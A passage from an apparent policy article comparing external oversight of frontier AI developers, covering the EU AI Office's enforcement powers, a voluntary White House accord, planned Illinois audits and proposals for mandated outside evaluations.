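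The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and appoint independent experts to help. If necessary, it can request access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

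The Office can therefore ask whether a developer chose the right scenarios, as well as whether it ran the tests it had planned. The EU Code gives the Office a standard, including the four specified risks and the requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations, but the Office still has to interpret vague terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. A developer could argue that four days of access through a chat window was appropriate, and the Office would need specialists to explain why it was not.

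The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to monitor their models' abilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and each company can largely choose the auditor and the questions. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as support for this commitment, according to ITPro. If those agreements count, a company can have four outside assessors under the accord without any of them examining its tests for biological weapons risk.

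Illinois is due to make outside audits mandatory from 2028. Their value will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, modest promises will be easier to meet than ambitious ones, and companies may be tempted to promise less. Auditors could avoid this by also reporting which risk domains the framework omits, which routes to harm the company left untested, and whether its reasons for these gaps are convincing.

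Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. A minimum duration, such as AEF-1's 20 business days, would be easy to enforce but would guarantee evaluators only time. They would also need the right to see the developer's full list of risks and to choose some of the tests themselves.
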